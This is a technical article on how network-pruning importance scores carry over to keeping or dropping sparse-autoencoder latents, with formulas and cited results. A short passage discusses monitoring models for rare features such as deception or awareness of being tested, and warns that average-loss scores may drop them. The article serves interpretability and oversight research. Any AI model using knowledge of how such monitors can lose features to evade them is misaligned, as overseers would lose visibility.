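# Lessons from network pruning for deciding which learned features an interpretability dictionary keeps

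## Pruning a network and keeping a dictionary entry

Network pruning removes parts of a neural network to make it smaller or reduce the computation needed to run it. A network computes its output through layers of units, such as neurons, image filters or attention heads. The connections between units have weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Researchers have pruned weights and units since the late 1980s, usually by scoring each for importance and removing those with low scores.

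A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger model, most often a language model, so that people can interpret that activity. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer of the model produces an activation vector, a list of numbers. The SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary, whose entries are called latents. People who build dictionaries make decisions much like pruning decisions when they overwrite latents that never fire, switch some off, and keep or study only a subset. It is not yet known whether importance measured during training identifies the features that a person overseeing the model needs.

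### Scoring, masking and retraining

Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, write a model as $f(x; W)$, where $x$ is the input and $W$ the weights. Pruning turns it into $f(x; M \odot W')$, where $M$ is a mask, a vector with a zero or one for each weight, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A zero in the mask sets the corresponding weight to zero. The weights $W'$ may differ from $W$ because of retraining.

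Nearly every method in the survey's 81 papers follows the same procedure. Researchers train the network until it stops improving, score each weight or unit, set the mask to zero for those with the lowest scores, and train the remainder further to recover lost accuracy. Many methods repeat the last three steps, removing a little more each time.

Removing single weights leaves irregular gaps that speed up computation only with special hardware or software, while removing whole units leaves a smaller network of ordinary shape. Whole units are also the closer parallel to latents. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) distinguishes pruning before, during and after training, and treats dynamic pruning, which selects a different subnetwork for each input, as a separate category.

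Researchers usually judge a pruned network by its accuracy at a given size or speed. Blalock and colleagues found that various methods compress networks significantly with little or no loss of accuracy, and that light pruning sometimes raises accuracy. The evidence for the scores used to choose which parts to remove is weaker. Many scores beat random removal when removing a large part of the network, but not always when removing a small part, and about half of the papers compared their method with at most one other. The literature therefore supports the claim that networks contain dispensable parts better than it supports any one way of finding them.

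### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons and each feature has a direction spread over many neurons. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover these directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that SAEs build on decades of work in sparse coding.

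Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector and let the dictionary have $n$ latents, usually many more than $\mathbf{x}$ has entries. The encoder computes one number per latent, and the decoder adds up directions:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when latent $i$ responds, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The vectors $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ is the sparsity step, which sets most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero. A latent fires on a token when its entry $z_i$ is above zero. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the offsets to minimise a loss:

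$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S(\mathbf{z})$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and $S(\mathbf{z})$ is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents this way, using 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

They enforced sparsity with an L1 penalty, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and $S(\mathbf{z})$ is the sum of the activations. Every active latent adds to the loss, so training turns a latent off on tokens where it reduces the reconstruction error by less than the penalty it adds. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* by using TopK, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries for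 each token and sets the others to zero, so no penalty is needed.

TopK keeps the same number of latents for every token, however much information the token carries. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) applied the limit to the whole batch instead. Their encoder keeps the $B \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ tokens, so during training, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold estimated from the smallest activations that passed the selection.

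With any of these methods, a latent is only a candidate for a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two terms in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* because the method still has to establish that a latent matches a feature.

### Firing rates and dead latents

A latent's firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues call this feature density and report typical rates between one token in a thousand and one in a million. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent fires.

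Bricken and colleagues also found a cluster of latents that fired on about one token in ten million. They could find a meaning for almost none of these, and longer training made more of them stop firing altogether. A very low firing rate can therefore mark a failed latent, but it can also mark a rare feature, since larger dictionaries in the same experiments continued to reveal rarer features that did make sense. Where the firing rates of the two groups overlapped, the researchers needed further measurements of each latent's weights to tell them apart.

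A dead latent is one that has not fired over a stated window of data, and the window differs between studies. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues use 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activation vectors at their batch size. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts latents as dead if they never fire in its evaluation set. The choice of window matters for rare features because a latent that fires once in 50 million tokens will usually look dead over 10 million tokens and alive over 100 million.

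Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's latents could be dead without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in a 16-million-latent dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways for a latent to die. Its value before the sparsity step may stay below zero on every token, or it may be positive but never rank among the $k$ largest. In both cases the latent's encoder weights receive no gradient, the signal training uses to adjust them, so the latent stays dead.

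Using identical settings, researchers found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They traced the difference to a constant offset in the activations. For most latents, this offset determines before training begins whether they will die. When a latent dies for this reason, its death is not evidence of whether a feature deserved a latent.

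### Where a latent stays or goes

On every token, the sparsity step discards the latents with small activations, much as dynamic pruning selects a subnetwork for each input. A discarded latent may still fire on the next token, but one that is never selected gets no gradient and dies. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes an "activation lottery" in BatchTopK, in which rare latents with very large activations crowd out weaker and more informative ones. The proposed remedy scores all latents over the batch and admits only a pool of high scorers. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, small pools made named concepts easier to locate but made reconstruction slightly worse, and no pool size was best on every measure. The better-performing scores favour latents that fire consistently, so they could exclude a feature that is rare but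 worth watching.

Resampling is more drastic because it erases whatever a latent encoded. During training, engineers reinitialise latents that have stopped firing so that they can learn something else. Bricken and colleagues did this four times in a run, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes dictionaries trained for 20,000 steps with resampling every 2,000. Gao and colleagues instead keep the existing weights and add a loss term that trains dead latents on the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction.

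A mask can select latents in the same way it selects weights. *LaPrune* (2026), a method for learning sparsity by gradient, trains an SAE with 4,096 latents under a mask, then replaces the mask at evaluation with a hard rule that keeps the 32 largest activations. Researchers can also select latents after training. Sparse probing, a test that Oozeer and colleagues used, ranks latents by how differently they respond to texts with and without a given concept, such as a sentiment, and passes only the top few to a classifier.

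People make a further selection when they decide which latents to watch. Bricken and colleagues published 90 dictionaries, concentrated on one with 4,096 latents, and chose latents that were easy to analyse for their detailed case studies. Nobody can read all 16 million latents in a dictionary like GPT-4's, so some ranking or search has to come before human judgement. A supervisor gets no benefit from a latent that ranks too low for anyone to examine, even though it is still in the dictionary.

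### Importance as a change in loss

A retention rule consists of a score, the data and time at which someone computes it, and a cut-off below which a latent goes. Many pruning scores aim, directly or through a cheaper stand-in, at the expected rise in a loss when a part is absent. For a unit or latent $u$, this importance is

$$I(u) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(f_t^{-u}, x) - \ell(f_t, x)\big]$$

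where $\ell$ is the loss, $D$ is the reference data (the inputs over which the score is an average), $f_t$ is the system after $t$ steps of training, and $f_t^{-u}$ is the same system without $u$. A value near zero marks the part as dispensable on those data. A negative value means that removal helps.

Measuring this directly requires an ablation, which means switching the part off, running the model again, and recording how its output changes. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) contrasts setting a unit's output to zero with replacing it by its average, which should disturb the network less, since a unit with constant output gives later layers no information about the input. To ablate a latent, Bricken and colleagues subtract its contribution $z_i \mathbf{d}_i$ from the activation vector and run the rest of the model. Each ablation needs its own run of the model,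 so researchers often use attribution instead, which estimates the same effect from gradients.

The formula doesn't specify which loss to use, on which data or at what time. Changing the loss alone can change whether a unit counts as important. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that affects only one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if it ruins accuracy on that class. The unit looks negligible on average but indispensable for that class, which is why *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a study of image networks, measures the drops in both overall and per-class accuracy. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that a unit irrelevant under one measure of value may be relevant under another.

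Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured how much a bad choice of loss for scoring attention heads can reduce accuracy in models that reason in text before they answer. Mishra scored the heads once by the loss on the final answer and once by the loss on the reasoning, then removed about an eighth of them from two models of 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 points lower with answer scoring than with reasoning scoring. The reasoning already states the answer, so predicting it again is trivial, the loss stays near zero, and the ranking of heads is close to arbitrary. At 7 billion parameters the results were too noisy to be conclusive.

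Dictionaries show a similar dependence. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE gave 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE with a loss based on the model's output and later activations gave it two. Ablating that direction after the first token barely changed the output, so most of the 593 latents contributed little beyond reconstruction.

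The reference data matter just as much. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, varying only the 128 text sequences used for scoring. With general web text, the pruned model kept 60.7% of its original performance on general language tasks and 0.4% on programming. With an even mixture of general, commonsense, programming and mathematical text, it kept 59.7% on general language tasks and 52.3% on programming. Average accuracy on two commonsense tests differed by less than three points across the strategies they compared, so that average alone would not have revealed the loss in programming performance.

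The methods also differ in timing. Pruning before training scores weights at their random initial values, pruning after training scores the trained weights, and resampling happens during training, based on a window of recent steps. The next sections cover these choices, first for a network's units and then for latents.

### Different purposes

Pruning and dictionary learning have different aims, which limits how far lessons from one apply to the other. Blalock and colleagues describe the goal of pruning as "a smaller network with similar accuracy". If two units do the same job, removing one serves that goal, and nobody needs to know what the job was. A dictionary exists so that people can find things in it, and Gao and colleagues treat the latents, rather than the reconstructions, as the important product of training. They note that an infinitely wide dictionary that fires one latent per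 token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no structure worth studying.

Some features that people hope to find, such as deception and awareness of being tested, are relevant to oversight, meaning that a supervisor would act on seeing them active. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring for a specific feature as one use of a good dictionary, and Barez and colleagues include monitoring among the safety applications in their survey.

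Average loss is a poor guide to such features when they are rare. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million and its absence raises the loss by 1 each time. Its importance, averaged over all tokens, is 0.000001. A latent that fires on every tenth token and lowers the loss by only 0.0001 scores ten times higher. Someone compressing a network would be right to drop the rare latent first, even though it might be the one needed to detect deception.

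Errors are also harder to notice in a dictionary. When pruning removes something necessary, accuracy falls on any test that covers it, and further training may repair the damage. Bricken and colleagues looked for a similarly simple measure of dictionary quality but found none that satisfied them. Gao and colleagues checked for 61 properties chosen in advance, but they acknowledge that this approach relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. If a rare property is missing from both the dictionary and the list of tests, the reconstruction error and test score will give little sign of it.

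## How pruning scores a unit's importance

Most pruning scores estimate the effect of removing each unit from one or a few passes over the reference data, instead of ablating every unit separately. These estimates rely on assumptions about how removing a unit changes the loss. When an assumption fails, pruning by that score can remove the wrong units.

### The slope of the error

Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the error on the training set without the unit minus the error with it. To estimate this cheaply, they imagined a gate $\alpha_i$ on the output of unit $i$. The unit works normally when the gate is 1 and has no influence when it is 0. The slope of the error at the open gate then stands in for the effect of closing it:

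$$\rho_i = E(\alpha_i = 0) - E(\alpha_i = 1) \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}$$

Backpropagation, which training already uses to compute gradients, gives this slope for every unit at once. The estimate is exact only if the error changes linearly as the gate closes. The slope fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky used a running average, with a weight of 0.8 on the previous average and 0.2 on the new slope.

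Large outgoing weights don't guarantee that a unit influences the network's output. The effects of the weights may cancel, or the receiving units may already be so close to their maximum output that more input changes nothing. The unit may also be nearly constant, in which case a fixed offset could replace it. In one test, a network had four inputs and needed only the first. The average weights on the inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, in line with how strongly each input correlated with the answer. The estimated relevance, however, was 0.46 for the first input and within 0.03 of zero for the rest.

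A second test involved a rule with an exception. One hidden unit handled the rule, which covered 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another handled the remaining input. With absolute error, their relevance scores were 1.49 and 0.17, so the exception unit would be pruned first. With squared error, the order reversed, to 0.029 for the rule and 0.033 for the exception, because the slope of squared error shrinks as the error does and the network had learned the exception last. Mozer and Smolensky treated the reversed order as a mistake because they wanted a network that people could describe by a simple rule, but someone looking for exceptions would prefer it.

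### Adding curvature

A slope says little about a fully trained network, because training stops where the average slopes are close to zero. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, therefore used the next term of the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope, its curvature and higher terms. They scored single weights instead of units. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\delta w_i$, the loss changes by

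$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j + \dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope for weight $i$, $h_{ii}$ is the curvature, and $h_{ij}$ measures how weights $i$ and $j$ interact. The $h$ values form a matrix called the Hessian. Even for their network of about 2,600 parameters it had 6.5 million entries, so they made three simplifying assumptions:

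- Training has converged, so the slope terms vanish.
- The interactions between weights are negligible.
- The terms beyond the second order are negligible.

Removing weight $k$ means changing it by $-w_k$, which leaves

$$s_k = \frac{1}{2} h_{kk} w_k^2$$

A weight's score is half the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight, multiplied by the weight squared. Computing the curvatures takes about as much work as computing the gradient. The formula applies at the end of training, when the network is assumed to have converged. A score computed earlier omits a gradient term that may be large.

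Suppose one weight is 0.5 with curvature 0.1, and another is 0.1 with curvature 10. Removing the first increases the loss by $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.0125$. Removing the second increases it by $\frac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 0.01 = 0.05$, four times as much. Pruning based on size therefore removes the second weight instead of the first, which pruning based on curvature would remove.

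Le Cun and colleagues tested the prediction on a network that recognised handwritten digits. The predicted and actual losses agreed until the researchers had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30% of the total. After that the two diverged, partly because interactions matter more when many weights are missing. With retraining, the researchers could delete about 60% of the parameters and keep almost the same performance.

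They also used the scores to decide by hand how to change a larger network, and removed an entire layer. Squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new data, yet the network misclassified fewer of the new digits. The loss used to compute the scores was therefore a poor guide to classification accuracy, which was what they cared about, even though the scores were computed on a trained network.

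### Letting the other weights compensate

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions. They found large interactions between weights in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, finds the lowest loss reachable when weight $q$ goes to zero and all the other weights may adjust. With $H$ for the Hessian and $\mathbf{e}_q$ for a vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere, the cost and the adjustment are

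$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad \delta\mathbf{w} = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}\mathbf{e}_q$$

If the weights do not interact, $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ equals $1/h_{qq}$ and the predicted increase in error is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage. The two predictions differ greatly when two weights have similar effects. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1 and an interaction of 0.9, and we remove one whose value is 0.5. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that the error will increase by 0.125. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the other weight by 0.45 to compensate, which reduces the increase to about 0.024. A weight can therefore look important only because the score ignores how other weights could be adjusted to compensate for its removal.

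Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network for exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Optimal Brain Damage, Optimal Brain Surgeon and removal by size each chose a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute the function, and retraining did not fix the other two. From other starting points the simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. On three benchmark logic problems, it matched the accuracy of a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), using 14, 15 and 4 weights instead of 58, 39 and 39.

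The drawback is that the Hessian of a network with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert.

### Weight magnitude as a special case

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero and uses no data, but it implicitly assumes that the loss has the same curvature $h$ for every weight and that the weights don't interact. Under that assumption, removing a weight $w$ raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, so ranking weights by size is the same as ranking them by how much their removal raises the loss. Hassibi and Stork described magnitude methods as the case of a Hessian with equal curvature in all directions.

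The assumption was clearly wrong in the problems they studied, but scoring by magnitude takes so little computation that it has remained in use. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a study of pruning and editing a small language model, notes in its history of the field that magnitude later worked well on large networks when fine-tuning followed. Fine-tuning can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for a poor choice.

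For whole units, the equivalent score is the size, or norm, of a unit's outgoing weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives a case in which this score carries little information. The networks learned addition modulo 31, which works like a clock with 31 hours, and some spread the computation over many neurons with nearly equal outgoing norms. In these networks, greedy pruning, which chooses one neuron at a time, needed far fewer neurons than magnitude pruning to keep test accuracy above the threshold.

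### Squared gradients and a test against true removal

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, returned to the slope, but changed what it estimates. They defined importance as the squared change in loss, so that a removal which lowers the loss a great deal counts as important too. Its first-order estimate for a weight $w_m$ with gradient $g_m$ is

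$$\mathcal{I}_m = (g_m w_m)^2$$

To score a filter, one can either sum this quantity over its weights or put a gate on its output and square the slope at the gate. The gate score is the square of Mozer and Smolensky's estimate.

Slopes are useful here even though Optimal Brain Damage treated them as zero and dropped them. At the end of training, the slopes average to zero over the data, but they usually are not zero on any one batch. Squaring before averaging keeps this variation, so the score measures how much the slope varies across the data. For losses based on log-likelihood, Molchanov and colleagues show that the score equals a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which is often used in place of the curvature.

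The order in which a method averages gradients and takes absolute values can matter a great deal. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) scores the weights of language models by magnitude times average absolute gradient. With 70% of the weights of LLaMA-3.2-3B removed, the pruned model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 17.1 (lower perplexity means better prediction). Averaging the gradients before taking the absolute value gave 32.3, because positive and negative gradients cancelled. This was also worse than scoring by magnitude alone, which gave 22.9.

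Molchanov and colleagues then compared their score with the effect of actually removing each filter. Using a few thousand pictures from ImageNet, a standard image collection, they set each filter to zero in turn, recorded the change in loss, and ranked the filters by that change. They called this ranking the oracle. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation.

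| Image network | Gradient score, all layers together | Gradient score, average within layers | Weight magnitude, all layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.587 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.300 |

The correlation over all layers was above 93% on all three networks. It was lower within layers, which suggests that some of the agreement comes from distinguishing important layers from unimportant ones. The correlation also depended on the gate's position. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, the correlation for the first layer of each block was 0.955 with the gate after a normalisation layer and 0.275 with the gate before it. Normalisation rescales its input, so it can hide the effect of slightly closing a gate that comes before it.

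Such estimates did worse in an earlier comparison. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (Sharma, Wolfe and Raj, 2017) compared first- and second-order estimates with the measured effect of removing neurons from small, older-style networks of about 100 neurons. The curves of error as a function of the gate were often too irregular for a straight line or a parabola to fit, and both estimates led to serious mistakes early in pruning. The high correlations from 2019 therefore show that the approximation can work on large image networks, but not that it works on every architecture, and a dictionary's architecture differs from both kinds of network.

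Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, instead used a score from interpretability called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output score and works backwards, dividing that score among the units of each layer so that the shares in every layer add up to the same total. The units with the smallest shares are pruned first. This score clearly outperformed gradient, Taylor and weight scores when data were scarce and the researchers did not retrain the network, and it was competitive or better when they did retrain. It depends on reference data as much as the others do, since a unit's share depends on the images passing through the network.

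### Scores for language models

Retraining a language model after each round of pruning is expensive, so recent methods try to choose well the first time, using a small sample of text. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced one of the most widely used scores, Wanda:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values of input $j$ over all tokens in the sample. Removing the weight changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$ on each token. Squaring this change and summing over tokens gives $W_{ij}^2 \lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$, which is the square of the Wanda score. Sun and colleagues therefore describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that measures the error in one layer's output instead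 of the whole network's error. Its competitor SparseGPT corresponds to Optimal Brain Surgeon, because it accounts for interactions between inputs and updates the remaining weights.

The size of a weight's input matters in language models because a few entries of the activation vector are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of these entries can affect the output more than a large weight elsewhere. Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights of LLaMA-7B, which had averaged 60.0% accuracy on seven tasks. Accuracy fell to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT. On LLaMA-2-70B, which is ten times larger, accuracy went from 67.1% to 60.9% with magnitude pruning, 67.0% with Wanda and 67.3% with SparseGPT.

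Pruning results depend on which weights are compared with each other, as well as on how they are scored. Wanda compares each weight only with the others feeding the same output and removes the same share of weights for every output. On language models, this consistently worked better than comparing all the weights in a layer, even when weights were scored by magnitude alone. Sun and colleagues did not see the same advantage on image classifiers.

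Magnitude and Wanda are still the standard pair for comparison. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* uses both, estimating the Wanda norms from 300,000 tokens. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) compares magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT by how well SAEs still work on the pruned model. On two tests that switch off the latents tied to a concept, magnitude pruning lowered scores by up to 60% and 80%, depending on the layer, while scores under Wanda and SparseGPT stayed within 15–25% of the original. In some of the layers where the concept scores fell sharply, measures averaged over all latents still looked acceptable.

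Wanda scores each layer separately, a limitation that other recent methods try to correct. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients computed over one region of the model. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) scores together the weights that produce queries and keys, two sets of vectors whose products determine which earlier tokens an attention head reads. Across 15 models with half of those weights removed, this score cut the error in the products by 60% on average relative to Wanda. The benefit to the whole model varied, reaching 5.94 percentage points of accuracy on Llama 2 70B at 80% removal, but Ilin and Richtárik also take their results as evidence that local reconstruction error is a limited guide to model quality.

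Companies that release smaller versions of their models usually remove whole units, which they score with simple measures. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral AI cut a 24-billion-parameter model down to 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters in turn, training each smaller model to imitate the original. Mistral scored feed-forward units by their average absolute activation over a large batch, and whole layers by the ratio of output size to input size. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) instead scores each candidate layer by temporarily removing it and measuring how much the model's output changes. This is practical because a model has only a few dozen layers.

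### When single scores mislead about groups

All these scores measure one unit at a time, with the rest of the network in place. Suppose two units always have the same activation and the next layer takes the maximum of the two. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has an importance of zero, but removing both deprives the next layer of their signal. A rule that computes all scores once and then removes everything below a cut-off will remove both.

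No improvement in the estimate can fix this, because the two scores are already correct. The missing information is in the interaction. For two weights with no slope term, the Taylor expansion gives the cost of removing both as

$$\frac{1}{2}h_{aa}w_a^2 + \frac{1}{2}h_{bb}w_b^2 + h_{ab}w_aw_b$$

The last term is absent from both single scores. When it is positive, the pair matters more than the scores suggest. When it is negative, the pair matters less. (The maximum of two equal values has no well-defined slope, so in that example even the expansion breaks down.)

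Sharma and colleagues trained a network to compute the cosine function, then removed neurons according to their second-order scores. The error rose sharply after a few removals, then returned to zero after the sixth. Training had made these neurons cancel one another, so removing only some of them caused an error that disappeared once the rest were removed.

In another experiment they ranked all neurons once and removed them in that order. Performance began to fall immediately, even when the ranking was by true removal. When they recomputed the ranking after every step, true removal let them delete almost 60% of the neurons in a one-layer digit network without a major loss. Molchanov and colleagues also found that recomputing helped. Removing 10,000 units from ResNet-101 in one step gave an error of 25.3%, while removing them gradually gave 24.6%.

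Recomputing the scores after each removal solves the problem of the two identical units, because once one is removed, the other's score rises from zero to its full value. It does not find groups of units whose effects cancel, since removing the first member looks harmful. Checking every group would find them, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of units. Molchanov and colleagues checked every combination in one layer with 16 filters. When only a few filters were removed, the best combination was not much better than the one found step by step.

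Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, scores each neuron using its relations to other neurons. The method links neurons that respond similarly, producing one set of links from before the layer's nonlinear step and another from after it. A neuron gets a low score if its links contribute little to the main differences between the two sets. In a small digit classifier, removing groups with high scores lowered accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than removing groups with low scores. Wang still recomputes the scores as pruning proceeds.

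Dictionaries have the same problem because they often split one feature across several latents. A monitor might raise an alert when any of these latents fires, which amounts to taking the maximum of their activations. If two of them fire on the same tokens, removing either one does not harm the monitor, but removing both does.

The latents may also divide the tokens among themselves. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) describe one form of this, feature absorption, in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. Every text about India is also about Asia, so a dictionary can use one fewer activation by giving India its own latent and leaving the Asia latent inactive on texts about India. The Asia latent then looks like a detector for Asia but misses those texts. Dropping the India latent would remove information about both India and Asia, and the Asia latent's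 score would not reflect that loss.

### The same score for a latent

The importance of a latent for reconstruction needs no Taylor approximation, because the squared error is exactly quadratic. Let $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the residual, the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Let a latent have activation $a$ on some token and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1. Removing the latent takes $a\mathbf{d}$ out of the reconstruction, so the residual becomes $\mathbf{r} + a\mathbf{d}$. The squared error rises by

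$$\lVert \mathbf{r} + a\mathbf{d} \rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2 = a^2 + 2a(\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{r})$$

The first term depends only on how strongly the latent fires. The cross term depends on whether the remaining error points in the same direction as the latent. The cross term is negative if the latent has overshot, and if the overshoot is large enough, removing the latent lowers the error on that token.

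Averaged over all tokens, the first term is the firing rate $p$ times the mean squared activation on the tokens where the latent fires. If we ignore the cross term,

$$I \approx p \cdot \mathbb{E}[a^2 \mid a > 0]$$

The cross term can be ignored for a well-trained dictionary. At a minimum of the loss, multiplying all of a latent's activations by a number slightly above 1 leaves the loss unchanged to first order. If the loss is the squared error alone, $a(\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{r})$ therefore averages to zero, as long as the change does not alter which latents fire. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the cross term averages to $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[a]$ instead, because the penalty holds activations below the values that minimize squared error. Removing the latent also removes a penalty of $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[a]$. The two amounts cancel in the full training loss, so removing the latent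 raises that loss by exactly the firing rate times the mean squared activation.

Consider a latent that fires on 1% of tokens with a squared activation of 1, and another that fires on one token in a million with a squared activation of 25. Multiplying frequency by squared activation gives scores of 0.01 and 0.000025. The common latent's score is 400 times as high, although the rare one fires five times as strongly. To match that score, the rare latent would need an activation 100 times that of the common one.

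Summing Wanda's squared scores over all the outputs of a latent gives the same ranking. The weights out of a latent form its direction $\mathbf{d}$, which has length 1, so the total is $\sum a^2$ over the sample, or the number of tokens times $I$. The average absolute activation used for Ministral 3 also depends on the firing rate, since every token on which a unit is inactive counts as zero in the average.

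Splitting a feature across several latents lowers their scores further. If 50 latents replace the common latent above and each fires on a different fiftieth of its tokens, they each score 0.0002. A cut-off of 0.001 would keep the single latent but drop all 50, even though the two arrangements reconstruct the activations equally well.

The derivation assumes that the other latents keep their activations. But in a TopK dictionary, permanently removing a latent frees a place on every token where it used to fire, and the next-largest latent takes it. The replacement may reduce the resulting error or increase it. The score also measures only a latent's effect on reconstruction. Experiments would have to test whether it predicts the latent's causal effect on the model's output.

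Gupte and colleagues used Wanda to prune the weights of existing dictionaries, removing individual connections rather than whole latents. For GPT-2, removing up to 90% of a dictionary's weights raised reconstruction error only slightly at two of the three places they tested. This suggests that many dictionary weights contribute little to average reconstruction.

Pruning research also offers a score that leaves out the firing rate. Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token, much as a dictionary activates only a few latents. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score expert $j$ by its average contribution on the tokens where it is active:

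$$S_j = \mathbb{E}\big[g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x) \rVert_2 \;\big|\; \text{expert } j \text{ is active}\big]$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the expert's output and $g_j(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. An expert the router rarely chooses can still score high. Using this score, Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from two large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and lost at most 2% on code generation.

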